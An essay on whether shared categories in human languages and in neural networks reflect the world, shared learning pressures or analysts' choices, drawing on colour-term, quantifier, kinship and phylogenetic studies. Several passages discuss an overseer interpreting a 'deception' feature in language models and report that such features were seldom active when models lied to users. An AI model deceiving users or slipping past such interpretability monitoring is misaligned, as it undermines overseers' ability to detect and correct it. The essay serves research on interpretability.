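| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −5.13 |

Before the speaker says anything, the listener has four equally likely shades to choose from, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. "Green" leaves two equally likely shades, or 1 bit, so the word conveys 1 bit. "Light" conveys much less, because it leaves a probability of 3/8 for each light shade and 1/8 for each dark one, which is 1.81 bits of uncertainty.

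The lowest total is best, so at β = 2 the speaker should use "green" and "blue". Having a word for each shade doubles the complexity and gains only 0.19 bits, because she isn't sure of the exact shade. It is better only when β is above about 5.3.

Suppose the speaker has different eyes, so that she can always tell light from dark but confuses green with blue as often as she previously confused the two greens. The scores of the two-word languages swap, and her best choice at β = 2 becomes "light" and "dark", although the shades and the formula are the same. This illustrates the case for shared pressures. Two speakers with the same eyes would agree on their categories, but their agreement would not prove that the world comes divided into green and blue.

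Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the formula to the 110 languages of the World Color Survey and to American English. They represented each chip's meaning as a bell curve in CIELAB, with a width based on how far apart two colours must be for people to distinguish them comfortably. They used the same estimate of how often speakers need to mention each colour for every language, so only β varied between languages. Every language was close to the theoretical limit.

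They tested the model on languages they had left out when estimating those needs, to check that they hadn't just fitted it to the data. The average deviation from the optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier approach that measures complexity by counting colour words. The computed vocabularies also resembled the real ones more closely, with a dissimilarity score of 0.18 against 0.47. As β rises, categories in the computed vocabularies split at certain points, much as real colour vocabularies grow according to later versions of Berlin and Kay's theory.

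One weakness is that the model's estimate of communicative need came from colour naming, which the model is supposed to explain. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a later comparison of such estimates. An estimate based on frequencies in English text did as well as one based on naming, and both did better than estimates based on images. This is mild evidence for shared pressures, rather than the world, as the explanation, since what people talk about was a better guide to their colour words than what there is to see.

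What people need to talk about can differ from place to place, and their categories seem to differ accordingly. *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* tested this with words for snow and ice. Languages that use one word for both tend to be spoken in warmer climates, apparently because their speakers have less need to talk about either. But most analyses still assume that speakers of all languages have the same needs.

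### Ease of learning

Each generation also has to learn words from the previous one, and some meanings are easier to learn than others. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's main example is quantifiers, words such as *all*, *some* and *few*. If at least four guests ate chocolate cake, then at least four guests ate cake. *Few* supports the reverse inference. If few guests ate cake, then few ate chocolate cake. Linguists call a quantifier *monotone* if it always supports one of these inferences. "An even number of" supports neither, and linguists have proposed that no language has a simple word for it.

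To see whether learning could be the reason, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained neural networks on invented words. A network received a scene and a sentence such as "gleeb of the dots are red", classified the sentence as true or false, and got feedback. Over thirty runs, networks regularly learned a word meaning "at least 4" faster than one meaning "at least 6 or at most 2". The networks' design had no known bias towards monotone meanings such as "at least 4". In another experiment, networks learned colour vocabularies more accurately when the categories were more *convex*. A category is convex if every shade between any two of its members is also a member.

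A learner's preference must somehow become a property of a whole language. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) reproduced this process in the laboratory with 30 chains of 13 people. The first person in each chain saw a few colour chips labelled with made-up words. In 20 of the chains, a computer had assigned these labels at random. The person then labelled all 330 chips, and a sample of their answers became the examples for the next person.

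The random vocabularies soon became orderly. From the fourth person onwards, their distance from the World Color Survey languages did not differ significantly from those languages' distance from one another. Rotating the final vocabularies around the hue circle made the match worse, so orderliness alone doesn't explain the match. Nobody in the chains had to make themselves understood, which suggests that the way people see and learn can produce human-like colour categories without pressure to communicate. All the participants spoke English, and although their vocabularies did not simply turn into English, Xu and colleagues accept that a proper test would need speakers of many languages.

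Ease of learning also fails to explain a property called *conservativity*, which simple quantifiers in all languages appear to share. For example, to find out whether every student passed, you only need to look at the students. An invented quantifier can lack this property, such as "equi" if "equi students are at the park" means that the number of students equals the number of people at the park. Yet non-conservative quantifiers were no harder for neural networks to learn than conservative ones. This may be partly because the researchers encoded both parts of the sentence in the same way, and conservativity may come from grammar rather than the meanings of single words. In any case, a property can be universal among human languages even if a different kind of learner would not favour it.

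### Efficient but not human

If efficiency is a general pressure, artificial systems should respond to it too. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had pairs of networks play a guessing game. One network received a colour chip and sent one word from a vocabulary of 1,024 meaningless words. The other received that word and two chips, and had to pick the chip the first network had received. The researchers varied how different the two chips had to be, and 60 games succeeded.

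All the resulting vocabularies were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, and they fell short of it by amounts within the human range. They were also about as simple as human vocabularies, although nothing in the setup rewarded simplicity. At one intermediate difficulty, the best pair was right 98.79% of the time with a vocabulary complexity of 2.68 bits. Perfect accuracy was possible, but the researchers estimated that it would have required at least 3.75 bits.

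Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that efficient colour naming is a general property of communication with discrete words and doesn't depend on specifically human biology. But their networks received each colour as a position in CIELAB, a colour space modelled on human vision, so their input already reflected some of the biology of the people they resembled.

Categories can be efficient without resembling human ones. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated artificial colour vocabularies. They randomly chose three to ten colour chips as category centres and gave each colour mostly the word of the nearest centre. All of these vocabularies were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages, but 38% of them were clearly unlike any language in the World Color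 Survey.

This finding seriously limits what efficiency can explain. Efficiency rules out an enormous number of bad vocabularies, but it allows many good ones that no known language uses. If an AI system faced only the pressure to be efficient, we could expect its categories to be sensible, but not necessarily the same as ours.

Carlsson and colleagues then combined the two pressures. In each generation, a pair of networks learned words from the previous generation, used them in a colour game, and passed them on. The resulting vocabularies were efficient and tended to be closer to human ones than the random vocabularies were. Learning or communication alone produced this result less clearly. Matching human categories seems to require a particular combination of pressures, and these networks also had the help of CIELAB.

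Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik regard most such simulations as "how-possibly" explanations, which show that a pressure is enough to produce a universal but not that it did so in real languages. Monotone quantifiers, for example, now have three sufficient explanations: they are easier to learn, simpler to represent and more efficient to communicate with. To find out which pressures are necessary, researchers would have to remove each one while keeping the others.

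The answer may also depend on the subject matter. Human vision determines which colours are similar before anybody names them, but no sense organ does this for the meanings of *must* and *may*. In a study of such words in 27 languages, a model with no perceptual space accounted for a proposed universal using only simplicity and usefulness. Deception seems more like these meanings than like colour. If so, the evidence about colour may be a poor guide to the concepts that matter for oversight, and the pressures on a learner may have more influence on which acts it counts as deception.

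### What happens when the pressures change

If agreement depends on shared pressures, it should weaken when developers change the architecture, the objective or the training. A fair test needs equally capable models. Otherwise, someone who thinks shared concepts reflect the world can blame any disagreement on the weaker model.

Chaabouni and colleagues tried one such change by letting the networks send messages that were gradually less like separate words and more like continuous signals. The naming systems became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. The colours stayed the same, so the efficiency had depended on the kind of message the networks could send.

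Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026, *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*) changed the goal instead. Their networks first learned English colour words from about 12,400 human examples. They then played a game in which one network named a colour and another had to pick it out from three, and training rewarded them for success. Accuracy rose from 87% to 94%, but the words drifted away from English. The average distance between the networks' prototype for a word and the human one, measured in the CIELAB colour space, rose from about 10 to about 40.

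When the speaking network had 30 partners in turn instead of one, its categories became more convex and so more human in shape, scoring 0.31 against 0.24 with one partner and 0.32 for people. But they also moved further from the human categories they had started from, with the drift rising to about 49. Showing the networks rare colour words more often before the game reduced the drift with one partner from about 40 to 27.

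These experiments are uncomfortably similar to how developers train language models, which first learn from human text and then often get rewards for completing tasks. The comparison is only an analogy, because Zhang and colleagues used small networks that only had to understand each other, whereas a chatbot has to remain intelligible to people. They also measured words, and a model could keep using a word normally while the features behind it changed, or the reverse. Still, the networks became better at their task as their categories became less human, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

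*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on language models themselves. The researchers collected 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was. They then clustered the representations of these items from more than 40 language models and compared the clusters with the human categories.

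The models' groupings of items matched people's fairly well, scoring about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The match was much weaker for how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin being a better example of a bird than a penguin is. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

The training objective seemed to matter more than size. BERT-large, which learned by filling in missing words, has only 340 million parameters but scored 0.60 on the categories, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. BERT also reached a correlation of 0.38 on typicality, while most models that learned by predicting the next word stayed below 0.15. These results fit the idea that the objective shapes the concepts, but the two kinds of model also differ in architecture and age, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

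Shani and colleagues also draw a bolder conclusion, that models compress aggressively while people preserve nuance. They scored categories on complexity plus "distortion", which is how far items lie from the centre of their cluster, and the models' clusters scored better than human categories. I put less weight on this result because the clustering method works by making those distances small, which improves one of the score's two parts. The result also doesn't contradict the finding that human colour words are nearly optimal, because only the colour measure includes a listener who has to understand the word.

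Some evidence favours the world itself, rather than shared pressures, as the explanation for convergence. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented images in similar ways, despite differences in training data and objective. A supporter of shared pressures can answer that all these models learned from pictures that people chose to take, but that answer would be more convincing if somebody had varied the pictures as thoroughly as the models.

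Defenders of natural abstractions also reply, with good reason, that the world and the pressure are two parts of one explanation. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately because the physics of flight leaves few alternatives, and without that physics there would be no such pressure. Compression likewise works only if the world has regularities to compress. Defenders add that their theory defines concepts by information, so it does not depend on any particular measure of similarity. A reversible distortion of colour space would leave that information intact. This is true, but the speaker who confuses green with blue has lost information, so her best categories change.

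The physics of flight explains why wings look alike, but not which animals will have them. Similarly, even if a natural concept of deception exists, an overseer needs to know whether a given model still has it after further training. If a feature matched human judgements of deception when the model had only learned to predict text, she would need to test it again once developers had started rewarding the model for results.

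## Shared categories as a product of the analyst

Explanations based on the world and on shared pressures both depend on the agreement being real. Some linguists and anthropologists would first question whether it is. Researchers decide what to show people, which answers to count and what to call the results. If they base all those decisions on English, a survey of a hundred languages may just find English categories in every one.

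### A chart full of dry chips

The best-known warning is Harold Conklin's 1955 report that speakers of Hanunóo, in the Philippines, had four main words for describing colours. Two correspond roughly to dark and light. The other two separate greens from reds and yellows, but also what is fresh and moist from what is dry. Speakers used the "green" word for a newly cut piece of bamboo, which is brown, because it was wet. A linguist with a colour chart would never have discovered this, because the chips are all equally dry.

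Levinson (2001), in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, summarises the objection that the anthropologist John Lucy and others raised against Berlin and Kay's method. A linguist who shows speakers a chart of colour chips has already assumed that their language treats colour as a separate subject. The chips differ only in colour, so every answer looks like a colour word. The rules for basic terms then exclude many words that combine colour with something else. The linguist may misunderstand any that remain, because the chips can't show the rest of their meaning.

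Suppose a Hanunóo linguist wanted to study words for freshness. She collects 330 leaves, from newly picked to completely dry, dyes them all the same green and shows them to English speakers. They describe the leaves as "fresh", "wilted" or "dry", and agree fairly well on the best example of each. She could report that English has three basic freshness terms. Her data would be accurate, but the three-term system would come from her choice of leaves, because English speakers don't normally treat freshness as a subject with its own vocabulary.

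Paul Kay responded to cases like Hanunóo by suggesting that the words may have two senses, one for the colour and one for freshness. English *green* also has two senses, since it means "inexperienced" in "a green apprentice". Levinson is not convinced, because the same combination of colour and freshness appears in unrelated languages. The ancient Greek *khloros*, for example, meant "fresh" and "moist" as well as "green". He thinks that people who describe a colour by comparing it to fresh leaves have several properties of leaves in mind at once.

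Barbara Saunders and Jaap van Brakel went further than Lucy, arguing in 1997 that the science of vision places no significant limits on colour categories and that colour isn't an independent area of meaning. A reply, *Is there no cross-cultural evidence in colour categories of psychological laws* (1997), objected that the cross-cultural data indicate at least weak limits. If the limits only make some categories more likely than others, exceptions don't refute them.

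### Rossel Island

At Kay's suggestion, Levinson tested the theory on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. About 3,500 people live there, and their language, Yélî Dnye, has no known relatives. It also has no word for colour. The closest way to ask about a thing's colour is "Its body, what is it like?", and a speaker could just as well answer with a size or a taste.

Nearly all the colour expressions refer to things. The expression for white repeats the name of a white cockatoo, the one for red repeats the name of a red parrot, and the one for green is a phrase for fresh tree leaves. People compared the blue chip to a nut, the sea or the sky, and some had no expression for it.

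Levinson showed seven speakers the 330 chips of the World Color Survey one at a time. The task took about two hours per person, and none of them was comfortable with it. They often said that some old man or other would have known how to describe the chip. On average they had no colour description for 41% of the chips that had a hue, even though Levinson counted phrases like "not really red" as descriptions. The figure ranged from 24% to 72% across speakers.

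Berlin and Kay's theory assumed that every language has a small set of basic terms that together cover all colours. If Yélî Dnye has only three, for white, black and red, the later version of the theory predicts that "black" will also cover green and blue. But "black" covered just 13 colour chips on average, and speakers refused to use it for dark greens and blues even when Levinson pressed them.

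It isn't even clear that the language has three. Levinson tried several criteria for deciding which expressions are basic, and they gave different answers.

| Criterion | Expressions that come out as basic |
|---|---|
| Grammatical form | White, black, red, dark red |
| Meaning no longer obviously refers to an object | Black |
| Speakers use it consistently | Black, white, green |
| Each expression has a single focus, as the theory expects only in larger vocabularies | White, black, red, yellow, green, blue |

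He suspected that the survey's researchers would have settled on white, black and red as the basic terms, but they would have had to use their own judgement to weigh the criteria. This is the best evidence in the colour literature that the analyst influences the result, because the theory predicts a language's colour vocabulary mainly from its number of basic terms, and here that number depends on which criterion the linguist prefers.

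The study is limited because only one of the seven speakers was a woman and the group had more schooling than most islanders. But Levinson points to similar signs elsewhere. In another study, English speakers named 95% of 65 chips, while speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, named 25%.

Kay responded by changing the theory. He and Luisa Maffi proposed that some languages start without a full colour vocabulary and acquire one later. Levinson worried that a theory with two routes might accommodate almost any exception. But the new version predicts that a language like Yélî Dnye will next acquire a single word for yellow, green and blue together, the colours not covered by "white", "black" and "red". Karajá, in Brazil, has such a word, which the older theory could not explain.

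### Testing the wrong boundary

Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff (2000) found a different kind of mismatch among the Berinmo, who also live in Papua New Guinea. Berinmo has five basic colour words. It has no boundary between green and blue, but it has one between *nol* (green, blue and purple) and *wor* (yellow, orange and khaki). English speakers were better at remembering which of two colours they had seen when the colours were on opposite sides of the boundary between green and blue. Berinmo speakers had this advantage at the boundary between *nol* and *wor*. A researcher who tested only the English boundary would have concluded that the Berinmo lack a distinction, and would have missed the distinction between *nol* and *wor*, which English doesn't make.

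Jameson (2005), in *Culture and Cognition*, lists this study among several that failed to find universal best examples of colours. Kay and Terry Regier answered in 2007 that Berinmo's colour boundaries are still closer to those of other languages than chance would predict. Both sides could be right, because words may improve people's memory at the boundaries of their own language even if those boundaries tend to fall in similar places around the world.

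Levinson and Nicholas Evans extended the criticism far beyond colour in *The Myth of Language Universals* (2009). They argued that almost nothing is common to all languages, and that most proposed universals are false, untestable or only tendencies. In reply, Mark Baker maintained that universals exist but are more abstract than anything visible on a language's surface. Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff argued that people can share a mental toolkit without every language using every tool. These positions are reasonable, but they leave more room for the analyst, who can make two languages look alike much more easily by describing each at whatever level of abstraction fits best.

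Evans and Levinson regarded the tendencies as real. They attributed them to history, human cognition and the demands of communication, so their explanation relies partly on shared pressures.

### Comparative concepts

Even if researchers can't avoid bringing categories with them, they can keep track of which categories are their own. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, distinguishes *descriptive categories*, which belong to one language, from *comparative concepts*, which linguists create to compare languages. In a later paper, Haspelmath complained that linguists routinely give both the same name. For example, "relative clause" can mean a construction with particular rules in one language, or anything in any language that fits a linguist's definition.

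Suppose a typologist defines a "red word" as any expression that most speakers apply to a certain bright red chip. English *red* and the doubled parrot name on Rossel Island might both fit this comparative concept, but the descriptive categories are very different. Rossel speakers also use another doubled parrot name for much the same colours, and some reserve a third expression for dark red. English speakers treat dark red as a kind of red, but Levinson could not persuade anyone on Rossel to do so.

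The color chips also belong to the analyst rather than to the languages, because Haspelmath counts nonverbal stimuli among comparative concepts. He doesn't object to comparing languages this way. A typologist can truthfully report how many languages have a word for red, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the languages share a category. In his view, cross-linguistic claims are about things that occur in languages, not about the languages' systems, which can't be measured by a common standard.

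Many typologists think Haspelmath separates the two too sharply. Reiner, in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, argues against him that comparative concepts are categories that apply across languages. Her argument depends on what it means for something to be an instance of a concept, and it is appealing. If the parrot expression fits the definition of a red word, it is one, just as a parrot is a bird whether or not parrots have the concept.

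In *Lexical typology and semantic maps*, Rakhilina, Ryzhova and Badryzlova (2022) compare words for falling in about 40 languages and insist that typologists did not invent their categories. They started with Russian, where *padat'* covers both a cup falling off a table and a tree toppling over. They treat these as separate kinds of event because at least one language has a word that covers only one of them. Japanese, for example, uses *ochiru* for the cup and *taoreru* for the tree. Nenets, a language of northern Russia, has different verbs for falling on one's face and on one's back. Whenever they found a new distinction, they went back and looked for it in the languages they had already studied.

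This procedure lets analysts correct their categories using evidence from the languages. Rakhilina and colleagues believe that researchers will arrive at the same set of categories whichever language they start with. This claim would be more convincing if someone had started with Nenets and arrived at the same categories.

### What a feature's name establishes

The same distinction may apply to neural networks, although none of these linguists was writing about them. When researchers call a feature "honesty", they have picked out a kind of text and found that the feature responds to it. "Honesty" is then a comparative concept. It is useful for comparing models, for example to report that four have such a feature and a fifth does not. To say that honesty is one of a model's own categories, the researchers would have to show how the model uses the feature.

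Feature names are often less reliable than linguists' concepts, because a typologist can write down a definition and apply it to every language, while most feature labels are guesses. A more basic difference is that speakers certainly use their words, but a model may not use a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in its activations. However, AI researchers can turn a feature up or down and compare the model's answers, whereas Levinson couldn't remove the parrot expression from somebody's mind to see what else changed.

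*The Concept of Representation in ML* uses an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain the difficulty with relying on what activates a feature to determine what it represents. A certain state in an animal's brain occurs when it sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state represents a dog and that the animal has made a mistake about the horse. But the state could equally represent "a dog, or a horse in bad light", and then the animal has made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". A complete list of what causes the state doesn't solve it, because both interpretations fit the same list.

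The overseer's feature, which was active for both the car seller and the clinic, has the same problem. It may represent deception and be wrong about the clinic, or represent concealment and be right about both. The similar features in the other four models allow the same two interpretations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies this criticism to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because measures of similarity between models don't determine what any of them represents.

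One influential solution is that a state's content depends on its function, or what the rest of the system uses it for. If the animal's brain uses the state to deal with dogs, the state represents dogs, and it is in error when it occurs in front of a horse. Some philosophers derive functions from evolution, which seems to leave language models without any. In Nicholas Shea's version, a system can also acquire functions by learning, provided that its internal states reliably contribute to its success.

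On this account, the overseer needs to find out which later parts of the model use the feature, and how. If she switches it off and the model stops warning buyers about the hidden damage but still handles the clinic's records properly, that would support the name "deception". If the model also starts disclosing the records, "concealment" is the better name.

Even then, she would have to be careful in specifying the function. A language model learns to predict text, so a feature's function could be to help predict how people write about deception. Such a feature should be active when the model processes a crime novel, but it could serve its function perfectly and still be inactive when the model itself misleads a user. This may be one reason why deception features were so seldom active when the models lied in *The Secret Agenda*, although poor labels would also explain that.

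It wouldn't be enough for the model to talk about honesty correctly, either. Jameson reviews experiments in which colour-blind people arranged colour words by similarity much as other people do, even though they arranged the colours themselves differently. About half of the participants who were blind from birth also produced roughly the usual arrangement of the words. People can learn from others how words are related without making the distinctions that the words describe, and a model trained on text could well do the same.

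### Regularities that survive a change of method

The argument that shared categories are a product of the analyst is strong when a result depends on one chart or one definition, but weaker when the result holds after someone changes the chart or definition.

Kay and Regier's rotation test doesn't settle the matter by itself, because all the speakers had named the same chips. If some chips stood out because their colours were more intense, speakers everywhere might have organised their answers around them, and this would have appeared in the test as agreement between languages. Lucy and Richard Shweder made essentially this complaint about the chart in 1979. But Levinson cites an earlier study by George Collier that removed the differences in intensity and got the same results.

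Levinson's own data are even harder to explain away. He didn't select any basic terms before showing the chips one by one, and he was working in a language where colour is barely a subject. When he ranked the colours by how settled the expressions for them were, the order was white, black, red, green, yellow and blue, the same order in which Berlin and Kay thought languages acquire these terms. Although the chips came in random order, those a speaker described the same way generally formed a single region of the chart. The best examples of black, white, red and yellow were also mostly near the usual places.

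The colour researchers' results repeatedly surprised them, which would not have happened if they could only find their own categories. The survey recorded words that cover both yellow and green, which the theory of the time could not easily accommodate. Levinson used the survey's own chips to show that a large part of the chart can go unnamed. Hardin, in *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories*, concludes that Berlin and Kay's position needed significant changes but that many of its main ideas have held up, supported by various kinds of independent evidence.

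If one explanation of the agreement fails, the agreement may still have a cause other than the analyst. Jameson doubts that human vision makes certain colours special for everybody, partly because people with normal vision differ considerably in which shade they regard as, say, pure green. She still accepts that colour vocabularies are alike, but thinks this is because societies with similar psychological and social needs develop similar ways of talking about colour.

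The same reasoning supports part of the evidence about AI. Olah and colleagues found detectors in four image networks without looking for them, so human expectations can't easily explain those findings. In *SharedSAE*, most of the agreement remained when the researchers dropped a rule that made models use the same features, so the rule can't explain most of that agreement.

The features' names are much more vulnerable to this objection, because changing the model or the autoencoder doesn't change the labelling method. A better check would be to have somebody relabel the overseer's feature using a different selection of passages, including the ones about the clinic and the fund manager. If the new label is "keeping information from people", the agreement between the five models still holds, but the word "deception" came from the analyst.

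## Are languages and models independent cases?

Whether a language uses pitch to tell words apart correlates with whether acacia trees grow where people speak it. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) repeats this example from two linguists who used it to warn colleagues about such findings. The trees presumably don't affect speech. But neighbouring languages often share an ancestor or borrow from each other, and neighbouring places have similar trees, so a few historical accidents can produce hundreds of matching data points.

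Cases that share ancestry or contact are not independent evidence. This is called *Galton's problem*, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about comparisons between societies. For example, English *mother* and Hindi *mātā* descend from a single prehistoric word, so a survey that lists them as two languages with a word for mothers has counted one word twice. Agreement between such cases can be real, and hold under every change of chart or definition, but still be weak evidence of anything universal.

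### Two remedies

One remedy is to choose the languages more carefully. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes several ways to do this. In the 1980s, Perkins sampled 50 languages, with at most one from each large family and one from each cultural area. Dryer divided the world into five large areas and accepted a pattern only if it appeared in all five.

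Balanced samples like these leave out most of the world's languages and still can't guarantee independence. Two languages that look unrelated may belong to a family that nobody has discovered. Dryer acknowledged that the whole world might in effect be a single linguistic area, in which some features spread so long ago that they now look like tendencies of human language.

The other remedy is to keep all the languages and change the statistics. Felsenstein worked out the central idea for species in 1985. Two sister languages share everything that happened before they split, so any difference between them arose afterwards. Each pair's difference is therefore an independent observation, even though the languages are related. To test whether prefixes go with prepositions, a linguist can check whether, in each pair, the language with more prefixes is also the one with prepositions. Later methods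 do something similar for a whole family tree at once.

Jäger applied such a method to two correlations, and only one held up. The other was between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, this correlation was 0.39, but when Jäger looked at changes along the branches of the family tree, it was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Language families with more speakers per language also tend to have more sounds per language, probably because of geography and historical accident.

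The second correlation is between prefixes and prepositions. Among strongly prefixing languages, 92% have prepositions rather than postpositions (which follow the noun), compared with 21% of strongly suffixing languages. The correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.35 when Jäger looked at changes along the branches, but it remained clearly positive. Neither analysis controlled for contact between languages, and Jäger describes methods that combine descent with geography as still at a very early stage.

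### How many proposed universals survive

Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a much larger scale in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*. They took the proposed universals they could test from an archive of more than 2,000 and expressed them as 191 claims of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". One claim is that languages which put the verb after both subject and object tend to have postpositions. The data came from Grambank, a database of the grammar of 2,430 languages, and the median test used 1,679 of them.

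When Verkerk and colleagues treated the languages as independent, 174 of the 191 claims held. Only 89 held after they controlled for the languages' family tree, geographic distance and large world regions. They then tested whether the two features in each claim had evolved together, with changes in one depending on the state of the other. Of the 89 claims, 60 passed, or 31% of the original 191.

| Type of universal | Claims tested | Claims that passed both tests |
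|---|---|---|
| Hierarchies, such as "no dual form without a plural" | 30 | 24 |
| One word order with another word order | 65 | 24 |
| Word order with some other part of grammar | 72 | 8 |
| Other, mostly links between kinds of word form | 24 | 4 |

The results depend somewhat on the choice of family tree. When Verkerk and colleagues replaced the tree with a list of which family each language belongs to, 67 of the 89 claims still held. A claim that fails isn't necessarily false, because there may be too few independent cases to support it. A claim's wording can also decide whether it holds. Joseph Greenberg's sweeping claim that exclusively suffixing languages have postpositions fared poorly here, although Jäger found good evidence for a graded version.

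Many of the best-supported universals date from the 1960s and 1970s, when linguists often relied on a few dozen languages, mainly from Europe and Asia. Neither the size nor the geographical bias of the original sample made a difference to which claims survived. A small sample is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a claim, but no claim can be assumed to hold until someone tests it. If the same is true of AI, researchers can't judge whether a feature is universal by whether they have found it in four models or forty.

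That inference is a loose analogy, because all 191 claims are about grammar. Grambank doesn't cover word meaning, so Verkerk and colleagues left out universals of meaning. Their one-third figure doesn't estimate how many shared categories would survive in languages or models.

### Inherited meanings

In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015) studied word meaning in a balanced sample of 81 languages from different families and regions. They chose 22 basic concepts, such as sun, sea and stone, looked up the words for each in dictionaries, then translated each word back to see what else it could mean. In Lakhota, for example, *wi* can mean sun, moon or month. Each shared word counted as a link between two meanings, and the links formed clusters. One cluster concerned water, another stone and mountains, and a looser one included sky, wind,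 fire and day.

Youn and colleagues tested whether the clusters depended on history or surroundings by dividing the languages by region, climate, landscape and whether they had a literary tradition. For each group, they built a tree of meanings, with closely linked meanings on neighbouring branches. They compared two trees by taking every set of three meanings and checking whether the same two were closest in both trees. In every group, for instance, sea and salt were closer to each other than either was to sun.

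The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of the sets. Each set has three possible answers, so randomly shuffled trees would disagree on two-thirds. The 56% was at the very low end of what shuffling produced, so the two regions share some structure. Youn and colleagues also found that the distance between the regions was no larger than the distance between randomly drawn groups of languages, so they found no effect of region.

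They conclude that the structure is mainly due to universal features of human cognition and language use. This seems too strong, because the two trees still disagree on more than half of the sets. If random groups of languages differ that much, the test could miss real regional differences. The result also concerns which meanings share a word, and is only weak evidence about where any one meaning ends.

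In *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, Liang, Xu and Ran (2024) collected the meanings of 60 basic words in 61 languages. In 32 of the languages, the word for "foot" can also mean the leg or the sole. They attribute such links to universal characteristics of the world as the human mind perceives it. But the 61 languages come from only 13 families, so the 32 could represent far fewer independent cases. Liang and colleagues accept that their sample isn't perfectly balanced, and they warn that contact with English may have made word meanings more alike in earlier research.

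A similar worry applies to Kay and Regier's rotation test of colour words, which rotated each of the 110 languages separately, as if they were independent, although they belong to 45 families. If two sister languages inherited the same colour words, rotating them separately would break up the match, and the inherited match would count as evidence for a universal. A stricter test would rotate all the languages in a family together. The result might well hold, given how many families there are, but the published $P$ value doesn't establish that.

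Hannah Haynie and Claire Bowern used a family tree to study colour words in 189 languages of Australia's Pama-Nyungan family. According to Nash, in *Loss of color terms not demonstrated*, they found broad support for the standard theory of how colour vocabularies grow, but also extensive evidence that languages lose colour words. Nash disputes the evidence for loss, while Bowern and Haynie (2017), in *Reply to Nash*, maintain that it holds despite missing data. Support from one family is encouraging, but its languages all inherited their words from the same ancestor.

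Kinship terms look much less universal once shared ancestry is taken into account. Anthropologists have long taught that the way a society names relatives follows from its rules about marriage, descent and residence. For example, if people are supposed to marry a certain kind of cousin, their language should have a separate word for that kind. *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology* (Passmore and Jordan, 2020) ran 57 tests of 18 such theories on 176 societies from three language families. Only 19 of the tests gave any support. Two theories were supported in two families, and none were supported in all three.

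Types of kinship terminology followed the language tree and changed along different paths in different families. Passmore and Jordan sorted terminologies into six broad types, so they could have missed finer regularities. But Guillon and Mace (2016), in *A Phylogenetic Comparative Study of Bantu Kinship Terminology*, also found limited support for a link with social organisation among 83 Bantu-speaking groups. Even words for one kind of relative can change along different paths. Sheard, Bowern and colleagues (2020), in *Pama–Nyungan grandparent systems change with grandchildren*, inferred that the ancestor of 134 Australian languages had four words for grandparents, and that its descendants merged them in more than one way.

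This complicates the finding that kinship vocabularies around the world strike a nearly ideal balance between simplicity and informativeness. Passmore and Jordan argue that if pressure for simplicity were the main influence, different language families should have changed along similar paths. Both findings can be true if pressure for efficiency rules out inefficient vocabularies and ancestry determines which of the efficient ones a language has. A language that inherits an efficient vocabulary is additional evidence for that pressure only if the vocabulary had time to become less efficient and didn't.

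### Family trees of models

Language models, like languages, can be related to each other. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, list the main ways models come to depend on each other. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text, tune them with similar procedures, and often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called *distillation*. Many models also share an architecture. Two models fine-tuned from the same base are like sister languages, while two that learned from the same web pages, or from each other's outputs, are more like neighbouring languages that have borrowed words.

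Dryer worried that the whole world might be a single linguistic area. That is fairly unlikely for languages, but it may be close to the truth for language models. Most of them learn from much the same public text, so even a careful researcher can't assemble a balanced sample of existing models.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models by borrowing a method from genetics. They treated each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of the gene. They gave the models 128 short pieces of text, asked for the next few characters 32 times each, and computed the similarity of two models as

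$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \;\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}},$$

where $P_1(a \mid g)$ is how often the first model continues prompt $g$ with $a$. The score is 1 if both models always have the same probabilities and 0 if they never produce the same continuation. The trees captured known relationships well. For five recent models in a family called Mistral, the reconstructed tree had the same branching as the true one.

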